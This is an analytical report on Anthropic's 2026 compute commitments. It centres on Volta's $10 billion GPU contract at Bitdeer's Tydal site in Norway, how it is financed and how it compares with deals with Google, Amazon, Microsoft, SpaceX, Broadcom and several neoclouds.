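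Market conditions also explain part of Volta's borrowing cost. CoreWeave had to raise the margin on its $2.6 billion loan by more than a percentage point to sell it in July, and it still paid only about 1 point less than Volta. Volta was also competing for investors with a $42 billion loan for Anthropic, backed by Broadcom, which banks had begun selling about a week earlier, according to 李. Investors who wanted to lend against Anthropic's payments could choose that loan and have Broadcom's support.

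Volta's lenders also have little protection against losses. Cape Fear Advisors reported that CoreWeave borrowed 70% of the cost of its GPUs in August. Volta's loan would cover roughly 80–93% of the cost of its racks, at the banks' estimated prices.

### Doubts that Volta will deliver

*Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单* (钟, 2026) reports the bluntest public doubt about the deal. It attributes to Ed Zitron the view that the contract might exist mainly to help Volta raise money, and that nobody knew whether the parties would carry it out. The article gives no source for the remark and calls Zitron an editor at Wired, although he is better known for his own newsletter, which is strongly critical of AI spending. The attribution may be unreliable, but the doubt is reasonable.

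Some evidence supports this. Volta announced its investors and its $10 billion contract on the same day, and the contract clearly helped attract shareholders and lenders. Volta has never built a site of this size, and two large banks declined to guarantee the loan for its machines.

The margin over SOFR that investors asked for gives a rough upper limit on how likely they thought Volta was to default. Goldman Sachs analysts expected lenders to recover about 56 cents on the dollar from defaulted US leveraged loans, 李 reported. At that recovery rate, if the margin covered only expected losses, it would imply a default risk of about 14% a year. The investors' own estimate was probably well below 14%, since they also want a reward for taking the risk and for holding a loan that is hard to sell. But the same analysts expected about 5% of US leveraged loans to default in 2027, so Volta's lenders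 may well have considered it riskier than the average borrower.

The evidence that the deal is more than a fund-raising story is stronger. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs agreed to provide $1.3 billion if investors would not, so they had good reason to examine the customer contract first. Volta also signed a lease that commits it to about $2.7 billion of payments, nine times what it raised from shareholders. It would not have needed to take on that commitment just to get a good headline. Anthropic made $5 billion of short-term purchases in a single quarter, which shows that it has a clear use for the capacity.

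Volta and its customer therefore probably intend to carry out the contract. Volta's ability to pay for the machines and get them running on time is more doubtful. If the GPU loan failed to sell in October, a delay of several months is quite likely even if Bitdeer hands over the halls on schedule.

### What Anthropic would lose

Anthropic would probably lose little cash if Volta failed before the site opened. Customers normally pay for computing capacity as it becomes available, so Anthropic would keep the money it had planned to spend. It could lose more if it had paid a large deposit, because Volta's secured lenders might have to be repaid first.

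The missing capacity would cost Anthropic more. It would have planned its training runs and customer services on the assumption that it had about 36,000 GPUs, and would need to replace them at short notice. At the price Google pays SpaceX for bridge capacity, that many GPUs would cost about $300 million a month, compared with $139 million under the Volta contract, so each month of delay could cost Anthropic about $160 million extra. At the lower price Anthropic itself pays SpaceX, it would pay almost nothing extra, but it would probably get older chips, if any were available.

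A failure after the opening might disrupt Anthropic less. The machines would already be installed and powered, and Volta's lenders would have good reason to keep them running because Anthropic would still have years left to pay on its contract. The lenders could bring in another operator, but Bitdeer would still expect its rent, and Anthropic could face an interruption or a demand for a higher price during the negotiations.

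## Anthropic's suppliers in 2026 and Volta's share of the total

By December 2026, Anthropic had agreed to take compute, chips or data centre space from at least 14 companies and investor groups. Of the contracts with a known price, Volta's is the second smallest.

Most of the larger sums come from Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its November amendments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the contract terms in the October version, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) covers the minimum commitments in the 2 November amendment. The megawatt figures and chip types come mainly from company announcements, which Converge Digest collected in June in *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*.

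The best evidence for the smaller suppliers is often their own filings. Cape Fear Advisors reviewed those filings in July in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* and, four months later, compared them with the prospectus in *Adding it Up* (2026). Nick Patience summarised the terms for Nscale and Lambda on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's account of an October draft of the prospectus. The figures for AMD come from the news site Forkast.

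In the table, "filed" means that the figure comes from a securities filing by Anthropic or the supplier. A dash marks a gap.

| Supplier | Signed | Sum | Period | Capacity | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud contract | March 2026, amended to October | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | More than 1 GW in 2026 | TPUs | Sum filed (Sean); capacity announced (Converge Digest) |
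| Google and others, later capacity | – | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | – | TPUs | Filed (Zinner) |
| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Trainium | Sum filed (Sean); capacity announced (Converge Digest) |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Up to 1 GW | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Sum filed (Sean); capacity announced (Converge Digest) |
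| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | More than 300 MW at Colossus 1 alone | Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 | Sum filed (Zinner); capacity announced (Converge Digest) |
| Broadcom, chip leases | From June 2026 | Probably $125.2 billion before interest | Five years | More than 1 GW in the first deal | TPUs | Sum filed (Forlini); capacity from Epoch AI |
| AMD | – | – | – | 2 GW | MI450 GPUs | Reported (Forkast) |
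| Nscale | 2026 | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years | About 460 MW | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Sum filed (Patience); the rest reported by The Next Web |
| Lambda | – | $34.9 billion | – | – | Nvidia | Sum filed (Patience); chips reported (Parekh) |
| Akamai | – | About $11.6 billion | – | – | – | Filed by Akamai (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Volta | Announced August 2026 | $10 billion | Six years | 121 MW | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Reported (Stanciuc); capacity disclosed by Bitdeer |
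| CoreWeave | April 2026 | $6.8 billion | Several years | – | Nvidia | Reported (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Fluidstack | Announced November 2025 | $50 billion building programme | – | 1,428 MW at five sites | Mainly TPUs | Announced; sites from Epoch AI |
| TeraWulf | July 2026 | – | 20 years | About 401 MW | – | Filed by TeraWulf (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Macquarie and GIC | Announced August 2026 | – | – | – | – | Reported by The Next Web |

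Adding up the capacity column would overstate the total. Several entries are upper limits, and some probably include cooling while others count only the computers. The TPUs that Anthropic leases with Broadcom's help are also due to run in Fluidstack's data centers, so those two entries overlap.

### How the cloud contracts work

Google, Amazon and Microsoft provide the buildings, install the machines and run them. Anthropic has made a minimum commitment to each in return for large reservations. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, known as a true-up. For example, if Anthropic bought only $100 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $10 billion, before any adjustments that the contract allows. Microsoft delivers its capacity in blocks, and Anthropic can cancel a block that Microsoft has not delivered.

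Google and Amazon also invested in Anthropic. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps tied to milestones for compute capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic and can choose to recover some of that by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Volta is far too small to offer a customer comparable financing.

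SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its subsidiary SpaceXAI, which trains its own models. SpaceXAI had moved some of that training to newer machines, which left Colossus 1 available to rent. The first agreements cover roughly 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*. The lower count of 220,000 is for Colossus 1 alone.

Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or about $45 billion over three years. It has since bought much more, and expected its payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. The total could now be up to $120.5 billion, but either company can end the agreements early.

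Neoclouds also sell working machines, but their lenders want to see a signed customer first, so Anthropic often signs with them before they have financing, and sometimes before the building exists. By 19 November, Lambda had missed a deadline for a lease, which gave Anthropic the right to terminate its $34.9 billion contract, and Nscale had not yet found the financing its $44.6 billion contract depends on, according to Patience. CoreWeave is further along and planned to bring its capacity for Anthropic online in the second half of 2026.

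Volta's position in October was similar to Nscale's, since it had a customer and a site but no guaranteed buyer for its GPU loan. Nvidia's investment in Volta may not help much with the loan. Patience reported that, in the week of Anthropic's listing, Nvidia said its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective" and its commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and running capacity. If Nvidia holds Volta to the same rule, Volta will have to solve its hardest problem, financing, before it gets that support.

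Akamai, an older company best known for speeding up website delivery, also sells cloud computing. It doesn't fit neatly among the hyperscalers or the neoclouds.

### Chip makers that help to pay for their own chips

Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and backs most of the debt in the Apollo-led deal that pays for the first racks Anthropic leases. Converge Digest described the chips in that deal as Broadcom's own design, separate from Google's TPUs. This is probably wrong, because Epoch AI and Cape Fear Advisors both traced the financing and identified the chips as Google's.

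The October draft put these leases at more than $160 billion, according to Parekh, while Forlini reported $125.2 billion of five-year lease payments excluding interest. The two figures probably describe the same leases, with and without interest. Repaying $125.2 billion in five equal yearly payments at 9% interest would total about $161 billion, although the 9% rate comes from another part of Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic.

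That other part is a credit line for the rent. Broadcom has agreed to provide up to $42 billion through notes that carry 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt, where it accrues further interest, instead of collecting it in cash as it falls due. If Anthropic drew the full amount, the first year's interest would be about $3.8 billion, more than twice what Anthropic pays Volta in a year. The arrangement lets Anthropic start using the chips well before it has to pay for them in full, and lets Broadcom sell more of them.

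AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, combines chip sales with an investment. Forkast reported that the deal covers two gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips and up to $5 billion of equity. The price of the chips is not public, but two gigawatts is about 16 times the capacity at Tydal.

### Anthropic Direct

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic rents data halls and chips under separate contracts. A developer with land and a grid connection builds the halls. Anthropic rents them either directly from the developer or through Fluidstack, which rents them from the developer and runs the site. Anthropic then leases chips from a company that has bought them and uses its own software to assign work among them.

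Anthropic's stated aim, quoted by Global Data Center Hub, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Waiting to order accelerators (AI chips) lets Anthropic fill a data hall with whichever type is best or available when the hall is ready.

Five sites that developers are building for Fluidstack and Anthropic total 1,428 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. They range from 168 megawatts at Abernathy to 430 at Meridian Arc, so even the smallest is larger than Volta's share of Tydal. At Hawesville in Kentucky, TeraWulf is leasing about 401 megawatts directly to Anthropic for 20 years, with delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the investment firm Macquarie and the Singaporean state investor GIC will fund and own further American data centres and rent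 them to Anthropic.

Anthropic controls the programme's data centres but does not own them, although Forlini described the programme as Anthropic setting up its own. The first commitments came by July 2026, when TeraWulf disclosed its Hawesville lease, earlier than Forlini's date of around 30 September.

A cloud company charges one price for the building, power, chips and operation, and takes the loss if any of them costs more than expected. With Anthropic Direct, Anthropic avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin on the whole package and expects long-term savings, but it takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry. Some of its power and data centre contracts run for 20 years with annual price increases, and it pays the fuel costs of some gas-fired plants without a cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre provider's power purchases.

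The chip leases last five years, so a hall with a 20-year contract will need new chips about three times before Anthropic can leave. Anthropic has to pay for the hall even if it no longer needs the space. Volta will have the same problem at Tydal once Anthropic's six years are over.

| | Hyperscaler | Volta at Tydal | Anthropic Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the building | The cloud company | Bitdeer, which leases it to Volta | A developer, which leases it to Fluidstack or Anthropic |
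| Who provides the chips | The cloud company | Volta, with borrowed money | A leasing company |
| Who runs the site | The cloud company | Bitdeer runs the halls and Volta the machines | Fluidstack or another contractor |
| Anthropic's longest contract | Ten years, with Amazon | Six years | 20 years |
| Who pays for an empty hall after the chips wear out | The cloud company | Volta, until it can leave the lease | Anthropic, if its own lease is still running |

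Volta's contract therefore belongs with the neocloud deals, although the site resembles one from Anthropic Direct. TeraWulf and Bitdeer are both bitcoin miners that now lease halls for AI. Anthropic signed the long lease for TeraWulf's Kentucky site itself and can keep the site for two decades. Because Volta signed the long lease for Bitdeer's site in Norway, Anthropic can leave after six years but has no reported right to stay longer.

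### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $180 billion to $900.9 billion. They grew partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts, but they also include different things.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180 billion | 6 September | Commitments in Anthropic's own announcements |
| $530 billion | October | Data centre leasing deals |
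| $750 billion | 20 October | Cloud contracts and TPU leases in a draft prospectus, plus deals still under negotiation |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts plus the estimate for later TPU capacity |
| $780–810 billion | Late October | Readers' estimates from the first public prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, from the first amendment |
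| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same measure, from the next amendment |

The lowest figure comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), published before the prospectus was public. It matches the sum of three announcements: $100 billion for Amazon, $50 billion for the Fluidstack building programme and $30 billion for Microsoft. The $530 billion in Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* covers only leasing. Anthropic's filing listed $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started at the end of June, so Vaughan's total probably includes later deals.

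Of these totals, only the $750 billion includes contracts Anthropic had not yet signed. Parekh broke it down into about $450 billion of cloud agreements, more than $160 billion of TPU leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda account for up to $338 billion of the cloud agreements. That leaves about $112 billion for other suppliers, which would include Volta's contract if the draft counted it.

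Forlini's total in Fortune starts from a $417 billion deal that Anthropic supposedly signed with various providers on 31 December 2025. This is almost certainly a misreading. According to Global Data Center Hub, the same prospectus shows $54.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025 and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. Together, these come to about a quarter of $417 billion.

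The $417 billion probably covers only contracts signed after 31 December. The audited accounts in the prospectus end on that date, and companies normally add a note about major events since then. Anthropic signed its large Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts in the following months, which is consistent with this. If this is right, Forlini's total leaves out commitments Anthropic made in 2025.

Anthropic left the overall total blank in the October prospectus, so readers had to estimate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion, as did Parekh in a second post the same day. One possible way to reach the $780–810 billion range is to add the $245 billion of obligations that Anthropic took on after 30 June to Forlini's $542–567 billion, which gives $787–812 billion, though this may count some contracts twice.

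Another total adds the same $245 billion to two figures filed for the end of June: $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases not yet started. The sum is $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warned that these measures overlap.

Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with a total of $895.4 billion, which covers purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September plus those it signed afterwards. Rijo reported that nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The amendment also raised Google's minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, but that explains only a small part of the difference from the October estimates. Most of the difference probably comes from how readers counted, since Anthropic is unlikely to have signed some $90 billion of new contracts in a week.

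The $900.9 billion total comes from the 10 November amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, though it is not a forecast of spending. Sean noted that the obligations table omits an estimated $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity. If the total also omits it, the full amount is more than $1 trillion.

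However, Anthropic may never owe some of the money. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the commitments in the 2 November amendment depended on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or came with termination rights. Nscale and Lambda could account for up to $79.5 billion of that.

### Volta's share

Volta's $10 billion is about 1.1% of either November total. It is close to the $9.86 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

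The contracts have different lengths, so yearly payments are a fairer comparison. Volta's $1.67 billion a year is about a tenth of the average minimum for Google, which Sean calculated at $16.5 billion. The averages for Amazon and Microsoft are $11.0 billion and $6.7 billion. At the full SpaceX rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX as much in about 16 days as it would pay Volta in a year.

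Tydal is similarly small in megawatts. Its 121 megawatts are 0.8% of the 15 gigawatts that Parekh used as the figure for data centres Anthropic is trying to bring into service. But much of that capacity is still years away. Amazon planned to have nearly one gigawatt of Trainium chips running for Anthropic by the end of 2026, Google planned more than one gigawatt of TPUs, and Colossus 1 adds about 300 megawatts. If Tydal opens on schedule, it would supply roughly 5% of the combined capacity of these three sources and Tydal in spring 2027. Its share of all the capacity Anthropic can use would be somewhat lower, because Microsoft, CoreWeave and Colossus II also provide some.

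Anthropic probably counted the Volta contract in its filed totals. The contract dates from before the end of September, and Anthropic would have little reason to leave a $10 billion purchase out of a total that covers nearly all its compute.

Anthropic probably did not name Volta, however. Cape Fear Advisors compared the 10 November prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found that Anthropic and its suppliers tended to name each other when the contract was large. Anthropic did not name Akamai, whose contract is worth $1.6 billion more than Volta's.

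The Volta contract may also be part of the $213.8 billion that is conditional or open to termination, because Volta still needed a loan to buy the machines. Anthropic expected to incur only $4.3 billion of that sum by 30 September 2027. If Tydal opens on time and Anthropic pays in proportion to the capacity available, Volta would receive about $1 billion by then, which would fit within the $4.3 billion.

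## Why Anthropic bought from so many suppliers

By late 2026, Anthropic also had suppliers beyond those with its largest contracts. Parekh reported two, both bitcoin miners: Riot Platforms, which struck a $9 billion computing deal with Anthropic in August, and IREN, which had a multi-year contract that was still unannounced in mid-October. Counting Riot's deal, Volta's is the third smallest contract with a known price.

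Each supplier adds a contract to negotiate, a site to protect and a company that might fail. Anthropic may have accepted these burdens because compute was scarce, or because it wanted to depend less on its rivals, get better prices, use other companies' capital or protect itself against failures. Several of these motives could apply at once, but they explain different contracts, and only some fit Volta's.

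### A shortage of compute

The simplest explanation is that no single company could deliver enough compute soon enough. The shortage affected Claude's users in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) reported that in late March Anthropic tightened usage limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. By 2 April, paying customers were running into limits and outages, according to *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026). Later that month, *the great compute crunch* (Tech Brew, 2026) reported that frequent downtime was pushing some business customers to competitors.

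When compute runs short, Anthropic can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity elsewhere, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic limited usage in the spring and bought expensive short-term capacity over the summer.

Anthropic had badly underestimated its growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had planned for roughly tenfold growth heading into the first quarter and that demand was eight times higher, according to the website AI Productivity, which cited CNBC. In *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, Ojha took the resulting 80-fold figure as growth in usage over a year. It may instead be an annualised rate, since tripling every quarter produces 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, did more than triple, from about $9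 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion when it announced its spring deal with Google and Broadcom.

Anthropic could not correct the mistake quickly. It buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so it would have had to order most of its compute for April 2026 by April 2025. Anthropic wrote in its October prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its needs before.

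Amazon and Google could not have filled the gap alone. Parekh reported a projection by Measured AI, a newsletter on AI construction, that Anthropic's capacity would rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 gigawatts in 2026. Amazon and Google together planned to have about 2 gigawatts running for Anthropic by the end of 2026, less than half the projected total.

The smaller suppliers had sites with electricity. In April, the head of a cloud infrastructure company told the Wall Street Journal that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew. A buyer in a hurry therefore needed a supplier that already had a grid connection. Parekh said current and former bitcoin miners had picked up connections at old aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen projects that the big cloud companies had missed or turned down. Epoch AI pointed out that working with several such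 developers lets Anthropic build at many sites at once, instead of waiting for one company to find and develop them all.

However, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda and Volta all buy GPUs from Nvidia. If Nvidia cannot make enough, splitting an order among these five companies may change who gets them but does not increase the supply. Scarcity therefore explains why Anthropic uses a variety of sites better than it explains why it buys Nvidia capacity from so many companies. It also explains why Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

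Many of the contracts also came too late to relieve the shortage of 2026. SpaceX could hand over Colossus 1 within about 30 days, but Nscale's first machines for Anthropic are due in late 2027. LongYield estimated in May that $65 billion of pledged capital would take 18 to 24 months to become working capacity. Anthropic was using most of its long contracts to prepare for the next shortage. There is less evidence that suppliers missed delivery dates in 2026. In the clearest case, Lambda missed a deadline that concerned a lease rather than a shipment of machines.

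### Dependence on rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. In the October prospectus, Anthropic warned that the three companies might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies", Forlini reported.

Both warnings are plausible. A cloud company knows how much capacity each customer reserves, on which chips and from what date, so a large new reservation might reveal that Anthropic is preparing a bigger model. A cloud company that runs short of capacity also has to choose between its own products and its customers' requests for more. Google ran short in 2026, since it rented GPUs from SpaceX as a stopgap. A contract can protect the capacity Anthropic has already reserved, but Google has no obvious duty to put Anthropic first for anything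 beyond that.

Anthropic has also limited its suppliers' influence through its share structure. According to the cover of the October prospectus, "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares without ordinary voting rights. The cover does not name these partners, but Google and Amazon fit the description. Anthropic can therefore take a supplier's money without giving that supplier a say in electing its directors.

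Anthropic's spending is hard to reconcile with a strong wish for independence. It has committed to spend at least $276.2 billion with its rivals Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Sean. That is 31% of the $895.4 billion total that Rijo reported from the 2 November amendment. Contracts with SpaceX, also a rival, bring the share to about 44%. In October, Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to its major cloud partners, Kahn reported, and $389.9 billion of that, or 82%, was with these four companies.

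The SpaceX contracts are also the easiest for a rival to end. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). By October, the two companies had moved the first date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027. This gave Anthropic five more months of security, but with 90 days' notice SpaceX can still withdraw far more capacity than Volta is due to provide.

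The chips Anthropic leases through Broadcom are Google's TPUs, so these leases also leave it dependent on Google. Together with the contracts with the four rivals, they bring the spending that depends on a competitor's data centres or chip designs to about $522 billion, or 58% of the total. But when Anthropic leases TPUs for a separate data hall, Google does not run the hall, so it learns less about the work there and cannot give the machines to its own teams.

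Anthropic's desire for independence therefore explains Anthropic Direct well, but only partly explains the purchases from neoclouds. It can't explain the large purchases from SpaceX, which make sense only if getting capacity quickly mattered more than independence.

### Bargaining power and the orchestration layer

A customer with several suppliers can push each for a lower price by threatening to take its business elsewhere, but only if it can actually move its work. Anthropic has built software that decides which work to run on which chips across its cloud providers. It calls this software a "proprietary orchestration layer" in its prospectus, and says building it took "years of significant investment".

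Using several types of chip is difficult because of the software that runs the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which Anthropic can copy to any data centre. The code that calculates with the weights is much less portable, because engineers write and tune the most heavily used calculations for a particular chip, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD each have their own programming tools. Engineers also have to check that Claude is as fast and accurate on every type of chip, since small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's answers.

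Suppliers also connect their chips in different ways, as the technical details that Converge Digest collected show.

| Chips | Anthropic's main sources | How the chips fit together | Work they suit, according to Converge Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium | Amazon | 64 chips share about 6 terabytes of memory | Large-scale training |
| TPU | Google, Broadcom leases | Cubes of 64 chips join into pods of up to 9,216 | Serving many users, some training |
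| Nvidia GPU | Microsoft, SpaceX, neoclouds | 72 GPUs with about 20.7 terabytes in a Vera Rubin rack | Sudden peaks, business customers |
| AMD GPU | AMD | – | – |

A model that fills the memory of one Vera Rubin rack would need four of the Trainium groups in the table, so engineers would have to divide it differently and plan for more traffic between machines. They repeat some of this work whenever Anthropic releases a model or a supplier introduces a new generation of chips.

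Customer requests are easier to move between sites than training runs. A request takes seconds or minutes and usually doesn't depend on other requests, so the orchestration layer can send the next one to a different site. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks, and moving it to another type of chip partway through could take more time than it saves. Anthropic therefore has more leverage over the price of compute for serving customers than for training.

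Prices in 2026 show little sign of this leverage, and sellers evidently had the stronger position. 22V Research (2026) put recent Vera Rubin deals with Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt per year. Such similar prices look more like a market rate than discounts won by playing suppliers against each other. Volta's price is lower, but that may be a discount to win its first large customer. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, largely because of short-term purchases.

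Minimum commitments further weaken Anthropic's threat to leave, because it can bargain only over what it buys beyond them. Its choice of chips may also narrow. 22V Research expected Nvidia's share of Anthropic's fleet to peak in 2027 and chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of the fleet by the end of the decade. If that happens, Anthropic will find it hard to threaten Broadcom or Google with a move to other chips, however many companies it rents from.

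Bargaining power is one of the weaker explanations for the 2026 purchases and is probably more important for later contracts. Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft and Google end in 2033. If chips are plentiful by then, the company will be able to compare offers from suppliers whose machines it already uses.

### Other companies' capital

Parekh noted that the 15 gigawatts Anthropic has agreed to rent or lease imply about $750 billion of investment. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, far too little for the company to buy the buildings and chips itself.

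Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the first leased TPUs and the five Fluidstack data centres. That is more than five times Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was below $9 billion when it announced the programme in November 2025. Investors funded the five sites before construction began, and Fluidstack starts paying rent as the developers deliver the capacity.

Smaller companies can bring in more of this capital because each borrows against its own site and contract. An executive at the neocloud Nebius told The Information that the company secures sites, finds customers and raises money at the same time. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Nscale applied for a share listing in September 2026. If the listing goes ahead, Anthropic's contract will have helped Nscale raise money from the public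 as well as from lenders.

This explains why Anthropic rents compute, but not as clearly why it rents from so many suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also pay for data centres before their customers use them, and they can borrow far more cheaply than a neocloud. If Anthropic had only wanted someone else to pay for construction, those three would have been the natural choice.

The debt structure suggests that even the largest companies preferred not to provide everything themselves. Google and Broadcom could support more Anthropic capacity by guaranteeing payments than by lending the money, but developers, landlords and equipment companies then had to borrow it.

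Suppliers pass the interest on this capital on to Anthropic through the price of compute. Anthropic benefits if having the capacity early earns it enough to cover that interest, and loses if it could have waited for a cheaper supplier.

### Protection against failures

A developer with one supplier could lose most of its service because of one fire, bankruptcy or refused permit. Anthropic has spread that risk, so Lambda's missed lease deadline threatened only about 4% of the total commitments. Using several kinds of chips also protects Anthropic against a design fault in one of them or a delayed chip generation.

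Buying from many suppliers only helps with failures that happen separately. Many of the neoclouds depend on the same lenders, so a loss of confidence in AI debt could delay several sites at once. Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD chips all depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for their most advanced parts, so an earthquake or blockade there would affect all four.

Protection against site failures also requires spare capacity, which Anthropic did not have in 2026. Its software can reroute requests from a failed site, but if every other site is full, Anthropic has to restrict customers or interrupt training. Until supply catches up with demand, having many sites reduces the impact of a failure, but users may still notice it.

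Having many suppliers protects Anthropic against some government decisions but not others. If one authority refuses a gas plant or a grid connection, Anthropic can use sites elsewhere. But in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which Converge Digest mentioned in its review of the company's infrastructure. The order applied to the models, so another supplier would not have solved the problem.

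Having many suppliers makes Anthropic's compute supply more resilient, but this looks more like a by-product than a plan. A company that cared most about failures would keep some capacity in reserve and avoid suppliers that can leave at 90 days' notice. Anthropic kept no reserve and bought from such suppliers because it needed all the compute it could get.

### The costs of a long supplier list

The most obvious drawback of using so many suppliers is that some are weak. About 24% of the commitments in the 2 November amendment were conditional or could be terminated. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic also added a warning to the amendment that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its partners lose access to financing. The conditions vary by company. Nscale only has to make its "best efforts" to find financing, while AMD's commitment depends on agreement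 over pricing and capacity as well as financing.

On 25 October, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. SpaceX competes with neoclouds for customers, so he had an interest in making them look risky, but the banks' reluctance to guarantee Volta's GPU loan that month fits his description. The suppliers Anthropic hired to reduce its dependence on SpaceX could fail before SpaceX does.

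More sites also mean more places to secure. A data centre that serves Claude needs a copy of the model's weights, and anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's permission or safeguards. Each new site adds staff, networks and contractors that Anthropic does not control directly. At Tydal, Anthropic would depend on the security of both Bitdeer and Volta. Encryption and restricted access can reduce the risk, but Anthropic has to check that every supplier applies them properly.

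The amount of duplicated engineering depends more on the number of chip types than on the number of suppliers. AMD adds a fourth type, which requires a lot of engineering, although two gigawatts of capacity may justify it. Volta adds very little work, because Anthropic already needs software for Vera Rubin to use its capacity from Microsoft.

Scattered sites are also less useful for the largest training runs, because the chips in a run constantly exchange results and sit idle when connections are slow. Converge Digest relayed reports that SpaceXAI used only about 11% of Colossus 1's theoretical computing power, and that it had trouble connecting the main site to others more than ten miles away. Ten separate 100-megawatt sites can serve about as many customers as one gigawatt campus, but they can't easily train one model together.

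### Why Anthropic chose Volta

Volta's contract is far too small to give Anthropic much bargaining power. It is about 1% of the total commitments, and Google or Amazon would hardly lower their prices because Anthropic could move some work to 121 megawatts in Norway. Independence from competitors is only a slightly better explanation, because although Volta does not develop competing models, its capacity replaces little of what Anthropic rents from companies that do.

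The deal is more relevant as protection against a SpaceX withdrawal, mainly because of its timing. SpaceX could give notice on one of its two agreements in January 2027 and end it by early April, just after the second half of Tydal is due to open. But Anthropic's payments to Volta would be less than a twentieth of those it expected to make to SpaceX. Even if Volta's newer chips provide more computing per dollar, Anthropic would need many more contracts of this size to replace SpaceX.

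Scarcity is a much better explanation. Bitdeer already had the site and its power connection, and it aims to open the first half of the site by the end of December 2026. Hut 8's Louisiana campus for Anthropic starts in the second quarter of 2027, and TeraWulf's Kentucky site and Nscale's first machines follow late that year. If Volta can finance its GPUs, Anthropic will get new Nvidia systems months before most of its other new sites open.

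Parekh relayed investors' and analysts' calculations that opening the Louisiana campus's 245 megawatts of usable compute one month early could bring in at least $1.3 billion of extra revenue, while leasing the chips might cost roughly $200 million. At the same revenue per megawatt, Tydal would bring in about $640 million a month, more than four times Volta's price.

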